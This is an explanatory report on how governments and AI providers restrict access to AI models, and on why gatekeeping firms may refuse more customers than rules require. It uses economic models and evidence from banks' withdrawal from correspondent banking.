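# Corporate over-compliance and the enforcement of AI access controls

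## What are AI access controls, and who applies them?

An AI access control is a rule that a government or provider uses to limit who may use an AI model or AI computing power, where they may use it, or which supplier they may get it from. These rules are enforceable because most people use the strongest models as an online service. The models run in data centres, and customers sign in through accounts that the provider can close. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without an account or the developer's permission.

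Governments rarely apply AI access controls to users directly. The US Commerce Department does not know who uses a given chatbot, but the company selling it has at least an email address and a payment card. Governments therefore make companies responsible for preventing misconduct by their users. A company with this duty is called a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper that fears penalties may turn away more people than the rule requires, while some of those it turns away get access another way. If both happen on a large scale, access controls mostly restrict firms that would have behaved responsibly without them.

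### Five kinds of control

The oldest tool is the export control, which requires a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods or technology abroad. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend US export controls to AI models. Its framework required a licence to export the trained parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded most of it, including the part on models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department can act more quickly by sending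 an is-informed letter, a non-public notice to one company that a named export needs a licence. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the department used a letter in June 2026 to tell Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from accessing two of its Claude models.

Providers set their own limits, by country or by ownership. OpenAI, for example, does not offer ChatGPT in China. Providers usually enforce country limits by geoblocking, which means refusing service to users who appear to be in a given place. In September 2025, Anthropic added a limit based on ownership. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in regions it does not serve, wherever the organisation itself operates. This rule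 would exclude a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, which geoblocking would not.

A company that cannot buy advanced AI chips can rent time on somebody else's, and governments have begun to limit that too. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips since 19 November 2026 if they know that the receiving data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Chip licences can also require buyers to control who uses the chips. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, lists among the conditions for advanced chips going to China and Macau that the recipient must screen its remote users and keep out the prohibited ones.

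Bans on a supplier, by contrast, depend on whose model it is, regardless of who uses it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may continue removing Claude from its systems and barring its use for Defense Department work.

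Some providers check identity before they give users access to a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme, since renamed Daybreak, that gives vetted security professionals fuller use of its models for work such as finding software flaws. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants go through a government ID check. OpenAI's help page also lists a paid plan and a physical security key as requirements. The programme is not open in every region, and support staff cannot override a failed verification.

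### One rule, followed down the chain

US export and sanctions law forbids American companies from supplying certain countries and named persons. The government draws up the lists and can refuse licence applications, but private companies then apply the prohibition themselves.

The developer is the first to apply the controls. Anthropic writes the prohibition into its *Commercial Terms of Service*, under which a business customer may not give access to anyone under US sanctions, must keep to the countries Anthropic supports, and must cooperate when Anthropic asks to verify its identity. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes, even mistakenly, that serving the customer is illegal. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore service once the customer has fixed the problem, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses in the meantime. The same clause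 also allows suspension on commercial grounds, where serving the customer "would result in a material increase in the cost".

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud company. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, offered the model Claude Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps the customer's data on AWS infrastructure, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for (AWS, 2026). AWS also asks Bedrock customers to complete a first-use form before they can run any Anthropic model. A reseller also refuses access on the developer's behalf. In June 2026, AWS withdrew the two models named in the Commerce Department's letter from all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's ownership rule also applies to customers who buy through third-party clouds, according to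 Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

The employer next decides which staff get a login. Under Anthropic's terms, the employer is the customer and is responsible for everything that happens under its account. It can exclude a whole foreign office if working out who there is eligible seems like too much trouble. Contracts can give it more reason to restrict access. OpenAI's addendum for cyber access requires an approved customer to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims that arise from misuse of the credentials, and it removes the usual cap on what the customer may have to pay. A manager who has read that clause has a reason to approve fewer colleagues than OpenAI would accept.

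Customers may also lack the information they need to apply a rule well. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a software developer whom OpenAI warned by email in 2024 about traffic from unsupported countries. The developer used several API keys (passwords that programs use to access a model) for different projects and could not tell which one the traffic came from.

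Users can refuse only for themselves, by declining to hand over a passport or by giving up. Every party above them has to consent before they get an answer from the model. Someone who sees an error message usually cannot tell which party refused or why.

### The comparison with banks

Banks have worked under a similar arrangement for decades, and researchers have studied it far longer than AI controls. A correspondent bank makes payments abroad on behalf of another bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* (2022) describes the simplest case, in which Bank A and Bank C hold no accounts with each other, so a payment between them goes through Bank B, where both have accounts. Anti-money-laundering rules require financial firms to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions, and Bank B may be liable if Bank A breaks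 them. Some large international banks responded by dropping smaller banks, often in emerging markets that they regarded as high-risk. Ending or refusing whole classes of customer instead of judging each customer's risk is called de-risking. A US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, said in 2016 guidance that it did not encourage banks to close entire categories of account without looking at the individual customer. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the guidance had any effect.

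An AI developer is in Bank B's position when a business builds a product on the developer's model and sells it to people the developer never meets. The parallel is weaker when the developer deals with users directly and can ask them who they are.

### Four things that look alike from outside

Gatekeepers can refuse access for quite different reasons, and the supplier ban on Anthropic helps to distinguish them. A defence contractor that stops using Claude in its Pentagon work but keeps it for everything else is complying exactly, at least as Anthropic's chief executive reads the rule. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He had an obvious interest in a narrow reading, and the Defense Secretary took a much wider one, ordering contractors to do no business with Anthropic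 at all. A federal judge in San Francisco has blocked that order, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A recurring difficulty is that nobody can measure over-compliance until they know what the rule requires, and for a while in 2026 the contractors could not know.

Suppose the contractor also drops Claude from its commercial work because its lawyers want to avoid a dispute with the Pentagon, although it could easily have kept that work separate. This is over-compliance: refusing or restricting lawful activity that the rule, properly read, does not forbid. Writers on banking use the term more broadly. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* applies it to any firm that goes well beyond the law or stays very clearly within it, including one that only collects more paperwork than required. Here, the term covers only refusals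 and restrictions of access.

Forced over-inclusion happens when a company cuts off permitted users because it cannot tell them from forbidden ones in time. The leading candidate for an example is the response to the June 2026 order. The order covered only foreign nationals, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer "to ensure compliance". The statement does not explain why the company could not cut off only foreign nationals. Paganini (2026) writes in *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* that Anthropic could not reliably identify them in real time. That is plausible for a service that had never needed to ask its users' nationality, but the explanation is a journalist's, not the company's.

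A company may also cite a rule to justify a decision it made for business reasons. For example, a contractor that already wanted a cheaper model could cancel its Claude subscription and cite the Pentagon as the reason. Banks also close accounts for business reasons, such as when the accounts are unprofitable, so *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (2024) proposes reserving the term "de-risking" for cases in which risk is the main driver.

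The same chapter draws on a 2011 South African study of a practice that had several of these causes at once. The law let banks run simpler identity checks on low-income customers opening a basic account, but many banks kept running the full checks. In interviews, some compliance officers said that changing the bank's computer systems would be expensive and might take years, which is close to forced over-inclusion. Others did not want to lose customer information that was useful for marketing, or feared penalties, including damage to their own careers. Customers would have faced the same checks whatever the motive. Because the study relies on what the officers told interviewers, it shows that these motives coexist but not how much each one mattered.

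One way to identify the cause of a refusal is to ask what would end it. A company that is complying exactly will stop refusing when the government changes the rule. A company that is over-including because it has no choice will stop when it gets a cheap and reliable way to sort its users. An over-complying company will stop when the rule becomes clearer or the penalty less frightening. If the refusal is a business decision, none of these changes will end it.

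Anthropic's ownership rule is hard to classify. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive put the cost to revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" and said the motive was to keep the technology from Beijing's military and intelligence services. The cost makes it unlikely that this motive was a pretext, though Anthropic may also have valued goodwill in Washington. Since Anthropic presented the policy as its own, it is best treated as an access control in its own right, and other companies can over-comply with it. A reseller would over-comply, for example, if it turned away a firm because of a 20 percent Chinese shareholding.

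### Three claims

The idea that access controls work through frightened companies is really three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

**Restrictions stop companies more than individuals.** Testing this means measuring leakage, the continued use of a service by the people a restriction was meant to stop. The South China Morning Post reported that users in mainland China and Hong Kong were reaching ChatGPT in 2024 through third-party apps and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Without a count of those users, the report shows only that the route existed. Companies also get round restrictions. Anthropic introduced its ownership test because some groups "continue accessing our services in various ways", for instance through subsidiaries in other countries, and BIS (2026) justified its chip-rental rule as a way to stop circumvention through data centres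 abroad. Leakage probably also depends on the kind of control, since an ID check with a physical key is much harder for one person to get round than a geoblock.

Testing whether companies refuse more than the rules require takes a settled reading of the rule and some knowledge of what the company could have done instead. If Anthropic had no way to sort its users in June 2026, shutting everyone out was the only way to obey, and the episode is better evidence of a badly fitting order than of corporate fear. If it could have sorted them within a day or two, a longer shutdown starts to look like over-compliance.

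**Excess refusals block useful activity.** A wrongful refusal, which denies service to a person or firm entitled to it, does harm only if they would have done something worthwhile with the service and have no good substitute. OpenAI concedes that its restrictions on attackers have hindered good-faith work, since a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone repairing it or someone planning an attack. But because of the same ambiguity, an over-broad refusal will sometimes stop an attack that a narrower one would have let through. Substitutes matter as much. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the June shutdown, so most of its customers lost only the difference between the best Claude model and the next best.

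## Why would a company refuse more than the law requires?

A company loses money when it turns away a lawful customer, so over-compliance needs explaining. The usual economic explanation is that the company expects to lose even more by serving the customer. It compares what the customer brings in with what the customer might cost, and it serves only if

*profit > cost of screening + (chance of a violation × penalty)*

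The chance of a violation here means the chance that remains after any screening. The penalty is everything a violation would cost the company, including legal fees and lost contracts. To keep the first example simple, suppose the government catches every violation.

### A client worth $20,000

A client would bring a company $20,000 in profit. There is a 0.1 percent chance that serving this client will break the rule, and the penalty for breaking it is $50 million. The company can spend $15,000 on investigating the client, which cuts the chance to 0.02 percent.

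| Choice | Profit | Screening | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve without screening | $20,000 | $0 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| Screen, then serve | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company refuses, although the client is almost certainly innocent. Screening and the remaining risk would cost $25,000, and the client is worth no more than that. The company would screen and serve an equally risky client worth $2 million, because it would expect to keep $1,975,000.

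Whether the refusal is wasteful depends on how much harm a violation does. If a violation does $5 million of harm, serving the small client without screening causes an expected $5,000 of harm, much less than the $20,000 profit. Screening either this client or the $2 million client is then wasteful, because it costs $15,000 and prevents only $4,000 of expected harm. But if a violation does $50 million of harm, the penalty is the right size, and refusing the small client is sensible unless the client would gain more than $5,000 from the service. Judging how much of a company's caution is wasteful therefore requires estimating the harm that one forbidden user might do, which is very hard for AI models.

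A penalty of ten times the harm would not be too high if the government caught only one violation in ten. The expected penalty for serving the small client unscreened would then fall to $5,000, the same as the expected harm, and the company would serve the client. The company's decision depends on how likely it thinks it is to get caught. A company that keeps detailed customer records and expects inspectors to read them may assume that it will always get caught.

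Raising the penalty improves the company's behaviour only up to a point. With a penalty below $18.75 million, the company in the example serves the small client without screening. Between $18.75 million and $25 million, it screens and serves. Above $25 million it refuses, and further increases only make it refuse more of its other clients. Cheaper screening reduces refusals. If the investigation cost less than $10,000, the company would keep the small client even with the $50 million penalty.

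Forced over-inclusion is an extreme case of the same comparison. If a company cannot identify the few hundred forbidden users among its million, it will almost certainly violate the law unless it blocks everyone.

An individual can make the same comparison and reach the opposite decision. Someone who uses a virtual private network to reach a blocked chatbot might face a 1 percent chance of losing an account worth $500. The expected loss is $5, so anyone who values the chatbot at more than that goes ahead. The user's chance of a loss is ten times the one the company refused to accept, but the loss would be a hundred thousand times smaller. The user also doesn't have to screen anyone. This argument depends on the stakes staying this small, so it wouldn't hold if the user faced prosecution.

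### When the rule is unclear

In the example, the company knew what the rule forbade and was unsure only about the client. Sometimes a company is also unsure about the rule. In early 2026, for instance, the defence contractors could not tell which uses of Claude they had to stop. Calfee and Craswell (1985) found in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that this kind of uncertainty can lead a company that cares only about its expected profit to comply too much or too little.

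In this model, a company chooses an amount x of a risky activity, which does L(x) of harm to other people. The law sets a limit on x, but the company learns the limit only after choosing. F(x) is the probability that the limit turns out to be below x. The company pays for all the harm it has done if it went over the limit, and nothing otherwise, so its expected bill is F(x) × L(x).

Let x* be the best amount for society, where a little more of the activity would do as much harm as good. The company stops short of x* if

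*F′(x\*) × L(x\*) > [1 − F(x\*)] × L′(x\*)*

F′ and L′ are the rates at which F and L rise as the company does more. The left side is the incentive to over-comply, because cutting back slightly improves the company's chance of staying under the limit and paying nothing. The right side is the incentive to under-comply. Whatever the company does, it has some chance of paying nothing, so it ignores part of the harm.

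For example, suppose each client of a certain type does $1,000 of expected harm, and the hundredth client brings in exactly $1,000 of profit, with later ones bringing in less. The best number of clients is then 100. The company thinks the legal limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. With 100 clients, it has a 50 percent chance of owing $100,000, an expected bill of $50,000. With 99 clients, it has a 49 percent chance of owing $99,000, an expected bill of $48,510. Dropping the hundredth client loses the company $1,000 in profit but cuts its expected bill by $1,490, so it drops the client.

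The company over-complied even though its guess about the limit was right on average. Calfee and Craswell emphasise this result because earlier writers had suggested that errors by courts would distort behaviour only if they were biased in one direction.

Weak enforcement can reverse the result. If the government checks only one company in five, dropping the hundredth client saves only $298, so the company takes on more clients instead. A penalty that covers only the harm done beyond the limit can also reverse it. A company just over the limit then pays almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell prove that uncertainty never causes over-compliance under such a penalty. They also find that under-compliance is most likely when the best amount of the activity is close to zero, because the company then has only a small penalty to avoid.

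That last condition assumes that the penalty is proportional to the harm, so it may not describe AI access controls, even though they aim to keep the number of forbidden users near zero. A fixed fine changes the result for the same hundred clients. Each client the company drops lowers its chance of a fine by one percentage point, so any fine above $100,000 leads it to over-comply. If the fine is $50 million, dropping a client saves $500,000 in expected fines, and the company cuts back to 50 clients, the most it can be sure is legal. Vague rules are therefore most likely to cause over-compliance when even a slight violation brings a large penalty.

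Calfee and Craswell also show that a risk-averse company leans further towards over-compliance than one that considers only expected profits. But Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that a rational company may respond to more uncertainty by changing its compliance effort only slightly, in either direction. The main harm to the company is then a higher chance that the regulator will object. They use this to explain why large corporations lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones to get them. Companies' complaints about vague rules are therefore poor evidence that they are over-complying with them.

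### Answering for other people's conduct

Unlike Calfee and Craswell's company, which controls its own behaviour, a gatekeeper has to answer for other people's. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, proposed four conditions for making gatekeepers liable, and Zittrain (2006) quotes them in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers must not be enough to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to stop the wrongdoers. Third, it must be able to stop them reliably, whatever alternatives they have in the market. Fourth, the law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

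AI access controls meet the first two conditions fairly well. The US government cannot easily punish a user in another country, and a developer earns money from subscribers, even those who aren't allowed to subscribe. The third condition is more doubtful, since a user refused by one company may be able to download an open-weight model. The fourth depends on the control. A developer can easily check a customer's apparent location, but tracing the customer's owners through several holding companies takes time and lawyers. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) adds that making gatekeepers liable is justified only if it helps to deter wrongdoing at lower cost than other ways of enforcing the law would.

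Kraakman also distinguished between kinds of gatekeeper. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer refuses people who fail a simple test, while a chaperone has a long relationship with its clients and can watch and influence what they do. (A third kind, the whistleblower, alerts the authorities.) An AI developer has the resources to be a chaperone to a few large corporate customers, but it is a bouncer to everyone else, and a bouncer's simple tests, such as which country a customer is in, will turn away many innocent people.

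Kraakman counted the burden on innocent third parties among the costs of gatekeeping, and later writers have looked at why gatekeepers ignore it. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, gives an example in which the penalty equals the harm. An auditor has two clients, one honest and one fraudulent, and the fraudulent one would do $800 of harm if undetected. For each client, light scrutiny costs the auditor $50 and the client $60, while heavy scrutiny costs each of them $110. Light scrutiny has a 50 percent chance of catching the fraud, and heavy scrutiny has a 75 percent chance. The auditor switches from light to heavy scrutiny because it spends another $120 and cuts its expected liability by $200. But the clients also spend another $100 between them, so the switch costs $220 in total and prevents only $200 of expected harm. A gatekeeper can therefore be too strict even when the government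 has set the penalty correctly.

Huang finds that letting clients pay the auditor for lighter scrutiny makes things worse, because the fraudulent client gains most from escaping scrutiny and will pay for none, while the honest one settles for light scrutiny. If liability then rises to 20 percent more than the harm, the honest client moves to heavy scrutiny, but the fraudulent one still pays for none. An AI company cannot lawfully sell an exemption to a customer under sanctions, so this finding applies only where the law lets the gatekeeper choose how closely to check.

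Prices can have a similar effect. In *Gatekeeper Liability*, Hamdani (2003) argues that gatekeepers will charge more to cover the risk of liability, and that the higher price may drive away only law-abiding clients, for instance if wrongdoers make more money from the service. He accepts that greater liability also makes gatekeepers monitor their clients more, so the overall effect depends on how well they can tell wrongdoers from honest clients.

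Competition can make gatekeepers stricter too. If two banks apply a sensible amount of scrutiny and one becomes slightly stricter, money launderers will move to the other, which then has to become stricter as well. Huang argues that both end up stricter than society would want, and cites banks' withdrawal from Caribbean countries as an example. Huang assumes that scrutiny bothers launderers more than it bothers honest customers. But honest customers can also change banks, and the fear of losing them should eventually keep banks from becoming even stricter.

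### Reporting everything

A bank can also protect itself by reporting its customers to the government. American banks must report any activity they consider suspicious, a term the authorities deliberately left vague. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, noted that the government fined banks for failing to report (Riggs Bank paid $25 million) but never for reporting an innocent customer. He modeled how this affects the reports.

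In the model, the bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees an imperfect sign of whether a transfer is money laundering, and then decides whether to file a report. The government can see whether the bank filed, but not how suspicious the bank found the transfer. It decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report.

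When fines are low, the bank doesn't monitor transfers. When they are moderate, it monitors transfers and reports only the suspicious ones. When they are very high, it reports every transfer, so the reports contain no information and the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would without any reports. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank has paid for monitoring and paperwork that achieve nothing.

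Suppose 1 percent of a bank's transfers are laundering and the sign is right 90 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 transfers, the sign marks 1,080 as suspicious, and 90 of those, or one in twelve, are laundering. The other 8,920 include only ten cases of laundering. But if the government has a 1 percent chance of uncovering each of the ten, and the fine is $25 million, every unmarked transfer carries an expected fine of about $280. Takáts reports an official estimate that a compliance officer needs between half an hour and three hours to complete a report. If that time costs less than $280, the bank reports all 10,000 transfers, and investigators find laundering in only one report out of a hundred.

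Surprisingly, fines should therefore be lower for more harmful crimes. The government investigates these crimes more intensively, so a bank that misses a case is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine deters it just as well.

Only the cost of filing discourages the bank from reporting too much, and that cost depends little on how valuable the customer is. But refusing a customer means giving up the profit from that customer. A frightened company should therefore report too many customers of every size but refuse mainly the less profitable ones.

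The evidence for Takáts's model is mixed. He found that the number of reports from American banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines increased. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. Regulators also complained that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. This fits the model, but national totals are weak evidence, because prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001. Takáts also had to rely on rough estimates to argue that the amount of laundering had stayed the same.

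A more careful test gave a different result. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential Italian data to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports as a result, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspection is a milder threat than a $25 million fine, so the Italian banks may have been in the moderate range, where more pressure still makes reports more useful. Takáts's model allows for that range but cannot be used to identify which countries are in it.

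### The employee who decides

In practice, an individual employee approves or refuses a client, and that employee's interests differ from the company's.

Suppose a compliance officer approves the $2 million client from the first example. If all goes well, the sales team gets the credit. If the client turns out to be forbidden, the officer's name is on the approval. If the officer refuses, nobody is likely to find out whether the client was innocent, because the company never sees what the client would have done. The company's accounts also show any fine it receives but not the profit it lost by wrongly refusing a customer.

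A single bad outcome can also hurt the officer more than the shareholders, who can spread their money over many companies while the officer has only one job. If risk aversion encourages over-compliance, as Calfee and Craswell found, the officer will be more cautious than the shareholders would like.

This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. South African compliance officers told interviewers that they feared for their careers, but they were explaining why they asked for extra paperwork, not why they refused people. Takáts models a bank that faces the same one-sided penalties, but he treats the whole bank as one decision-maker.

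A sales manager will want to know why a $2 million account is waiting for approval, and a compliance officer who blocks too many large accounts may get overruled. Nobody inside the company is likely to argue for the $20,000 client, and small customers can also struggle to argue for themselves. Huang describes a father who sent a doctor a photograph of his naked son for medical advice. Google identified the photograph as child abuse material and banned the father's account, and he lost his emails, photos and phone number. He seemed unable to get Google to review the case properly. One free account earns Google very little, so a careful review could easily cost more than the account was worth.

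A gatekeeper that is too strict with its small clients could easily be too lenient with its large ones. Huang recounts that after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, legal scholars blamed the conflict between an auditor's duty to police its clients and its wish to keep their business. Outside compliance advisers may have a similar conflict, since a client who finds them too strict can hire someone else. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira argue that the authorities should stop treating companies leniently for relying on outside experts, unless those experts face a real threat of liability or at least have to be transparent.

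### What the theory predicts

A company is likely to cut off first the customers who bring in little profit compared with the cost of checking them. These are not always the smallest customers. The company will probably keep a $240-a-year subscriber it can clear with an automatic check costing a few cents, but it may drop a $20,000 business client whose shareholders in four countries are expensive to check. Resellers are also likely to lose access early, because the company learns little about a reseller's customers by screening the reseller.

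The companies that over-comply most should be those with the most to lose. A small reseller whose entire business is worth $10 million cannot lose more than that, however large the official penalty. If it serves the $20,000 client from the first example without screening, its expected loss is $10,000, which leaves it with $10,000. Screening would leave it with only $3,000. So the clients that large companies refuse, including the rare one who really is forbidden, can end up at a small company that doesn't check.

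How many people a company refuses should also depend on how the government enforces the rule against wrongdoers. Huang considers a government that catches twice as many wrongdoers and halves their punishment, which leaves a wrongdoer's expected punishment the same. If each wrongdoer caught leads investigators to the company that served them, the company is twice as likely to face a penalty and will turn more people away. If the government instead catches fewer wrongdoers and punishes them more harshly, companies are less likely to be penalized and should refuse fewer people.

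Some findings would count against the theory. If companies refused very profitable customers as often as barely profitable ones with the same risk, they would not be basing their decisions on a comparison of profit and penalty. The same would be true if refusals stayed the same after screening became much cheaper or penalties much smaller. An audit might also find that the law really did forbid serving most of the refused customers, which would mean that over-compliance was rare. Such an audit would be difficult because a company usually learns little about the people it turns away.

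Closing small accounts is weak evidence by itself that a company fears penalties, since companies also close unprofitable accounts. Fear of penalties is a better explanation if companies facing a sudden increase in penalties drop more of their small customers than similar companies facing no increase.

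## Did anti-money-laundering enforcement make banks drop foreign banks?

Penalties against international banks rose suddenly between 2012 and 2014. HSBC, a British bank, paid US authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures to stop money laundering and sanctions evasion. BNP Paribas, a French bank, paid $8.9 billion in 2014 for breaching US sanctions. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) puts the total of such fines by US regulators at $15 billion in 2014. Large banks were closing the accounts of many foreign banks at the time and blamed the threat of penalties.

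Nearly every large international bank probably felt the threat of enforcement at the same time, so it is hard to compare threatened banks with unthreatened ones. Researchers have mostly compared countries instead, or asked banks for their reasons. Their evidence suggests that enforcement sped up banks' withdrawal from foreign banks and made it worse for countries with weak controls, but it doesn't show that enforcement caused most of the withdrawal.

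### How far the links fell

Banks send most instructions for cross-border payments through SWIFT, a messaging network whose records show which banks deal with each other. In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Rice and von Peter (2020) used these records to count each country's active correspondents, meaning the foreign banks that exchange payment messages with its own banks. If banks in Kenya send payments to three banks in the United States and two in Britain, Kenya has five correspondents. The world total fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018. The number of direct routes from one country to another fell by only about 10 percent, because a country that loses one American correspondent often has others.

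A relationship counts as lost in these figures when the messages stop, whichever bank ended it and for whatever reason. *Who's driving the ship?* (Nance and Tsingou, 2020) warns against treating every lost link as de-risking. It argues that in the debate about money laundering, the word also implies that the bank would have kept the customers if it had not feared its regulators. Nobody has counted the links that banks cut because of that fear.

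The decline continued after 2018 and had reached about 25 percent by 2020, according to figures from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks, reproduced by the World Council of Credit Unions. The newest update, CPMI (2023), runs to 2022. By then Latin America and the Caribbean had lost 47 percent of their correspondents, Oceania 38 percent, Africa 34 percent, Asia 30 percent and Northern America 19 percent. CPMI then ended its annual series, and an official of the Bank for International Settlements was still using the 2022 figures in Smets (2025), *Cross-border payments*.

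The places that lost the most include countries under sanctions, offshore financial centres and small islands. The table compares some of them with three less affected countries, using CPMI figures for 2011 to 2022.

| Country or territory | Foreign correspondents | Number of payments | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | −87% | −96% | −95% |
| Timor-Leste | −78% | +74% | +149% |
| Bermuda | −72% | −3% | −25% |
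| Vanuatu | −65% | +38% | +14% |
| Jamaica | −47% | +170% | +57% |
| Sweden | −43% | +22% | −8% |
| United States | −12% | +62% | +78% |
| Nigeria | −10% | +110% | +16% |

Sweden lost a much larger share of its correspondents than Nigeria did. Fear of money laundering can't easily explain that.

Syria's payments collapsed along with its links, but this was unusual. Jamaica lost almost half its correspondents while the number of its payments more than doubled. *Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, 2021) reports that the number of payment messages worldwide rose by about 45 percent between 2011 and 2019, and their value by about 22 percent. Even so, the value fell in 78 of 228 jurisdictions. Some of the growth may reflect longer chains rather than more payments, because a bank that loses its direct link to another country can send a payment through a bank in a third country, which may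 add a message to the count. Rice and von Peter could not tell how much of the growth came from these longer chains.

### What the penalties were for

As Nance and colleagues recount, a US Senate investigation found that HSBC had understaffed its compliance department, left flagged transactions unreviewed and treated foreign affiliates as low-risk when US law required the opposite. The bank had also helped clients get round sanctions on Iran. A British regulator said in 2015 that HSBC had failed to properly monitor $670 billion in transfers from its Mexican business, and that BNP Paribas had moved $190 billion in breach of US sanctions.

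Nance and colleagues conclude that a careful bank had little reason to panic. They add that HSBC could easily afford its penalty, which was 0.07 percent of its assets. The penalty was about an eighth of the bank's profit that year. But a bank deciding whether to keep a client compares the risk with the profit from that client, not with its total assets. Collin and colleagues cite a British bank that normally spent no more than £2,400 to maintain a correspondent account. Enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000. A bank that felt obliged to run those checks could lose money on a small foreign bank even if it thought a fine very unlikely.

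Some banks cut off customers in bulk. In 2014, Standard Chartered told thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates that it would close their accounts within a month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking*. The newspaper blamed penalties for the wider retreat. It also mentioned that Deutsche Bank had decided to close most of its Russian operations, but the bank was trying to reduce complexity and costs as well as risk.

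### What banks gave as their reasons

The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), an early and influential survey of banks' reasons for withdrawing, covered 20 large international banks, 170 local and regional banks, and the banking authorities of 110 jurisdictions. Three-quarters of the large banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships, as did about half of the authorities and a slightly larger share of the local and regional banks. A 2017 survey by the IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, found a decline at only 27 percent of banks, though the share was 35 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa.

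The World Bank let respondents choose as many reasons as they liked. These are some of the answers:

| Reason for ending or restricting links | Large banks | Authorities | Local banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering or terrorist-financing risk | 95% | 48% | 19% |
| International sanctions | 90% | 7% | 8% |
| Correspondent's overall appetite for risk | 85% | 55% | 37% |
| Low profits | 80% | 64% | 46% |
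| Mergers or other restructuring | 30% | 27% | 35% |
| Other financial reforms, such as capital rules | 30% | 14% | 8% |

Nance and colleagues emphasise the first row. The banks that cut the links blamed money-laundering risk, while the authorities and the banks that lost the links were more likely to mention profits.

The gap is weaker evidence than it appears. On average, large banks chose between nine and ten of the sixteen reasons in their questionnaire, while local banks chose fewer than three of fifteen, so large banks were more likely to mention almost any reason, including low profits. The authorities' 48 percent also covers only one of several answers about money laundering. When the World Bank combined the related answers, such as the cost of checking a foreign bank's customers, 73 percent of authorities had given at least one. Local banks may also not have known why they lost their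 accounts, because correspondents often gave vague explanations or none.

Other surveys produced quite different figures. In a 2014 survey by the International Chamber of Commerce, cited by Collin and colleagues, 31 percent of banks said they had ended relationships because of rising compliance costs. Rice and von Peter cite a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In that survey, about 40 percent of banks had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy, and 22 percent for compliance or reputational reasons. Another third or so had ended relationships that were no longer profitable "because of the required due diligence or other economic reasons".

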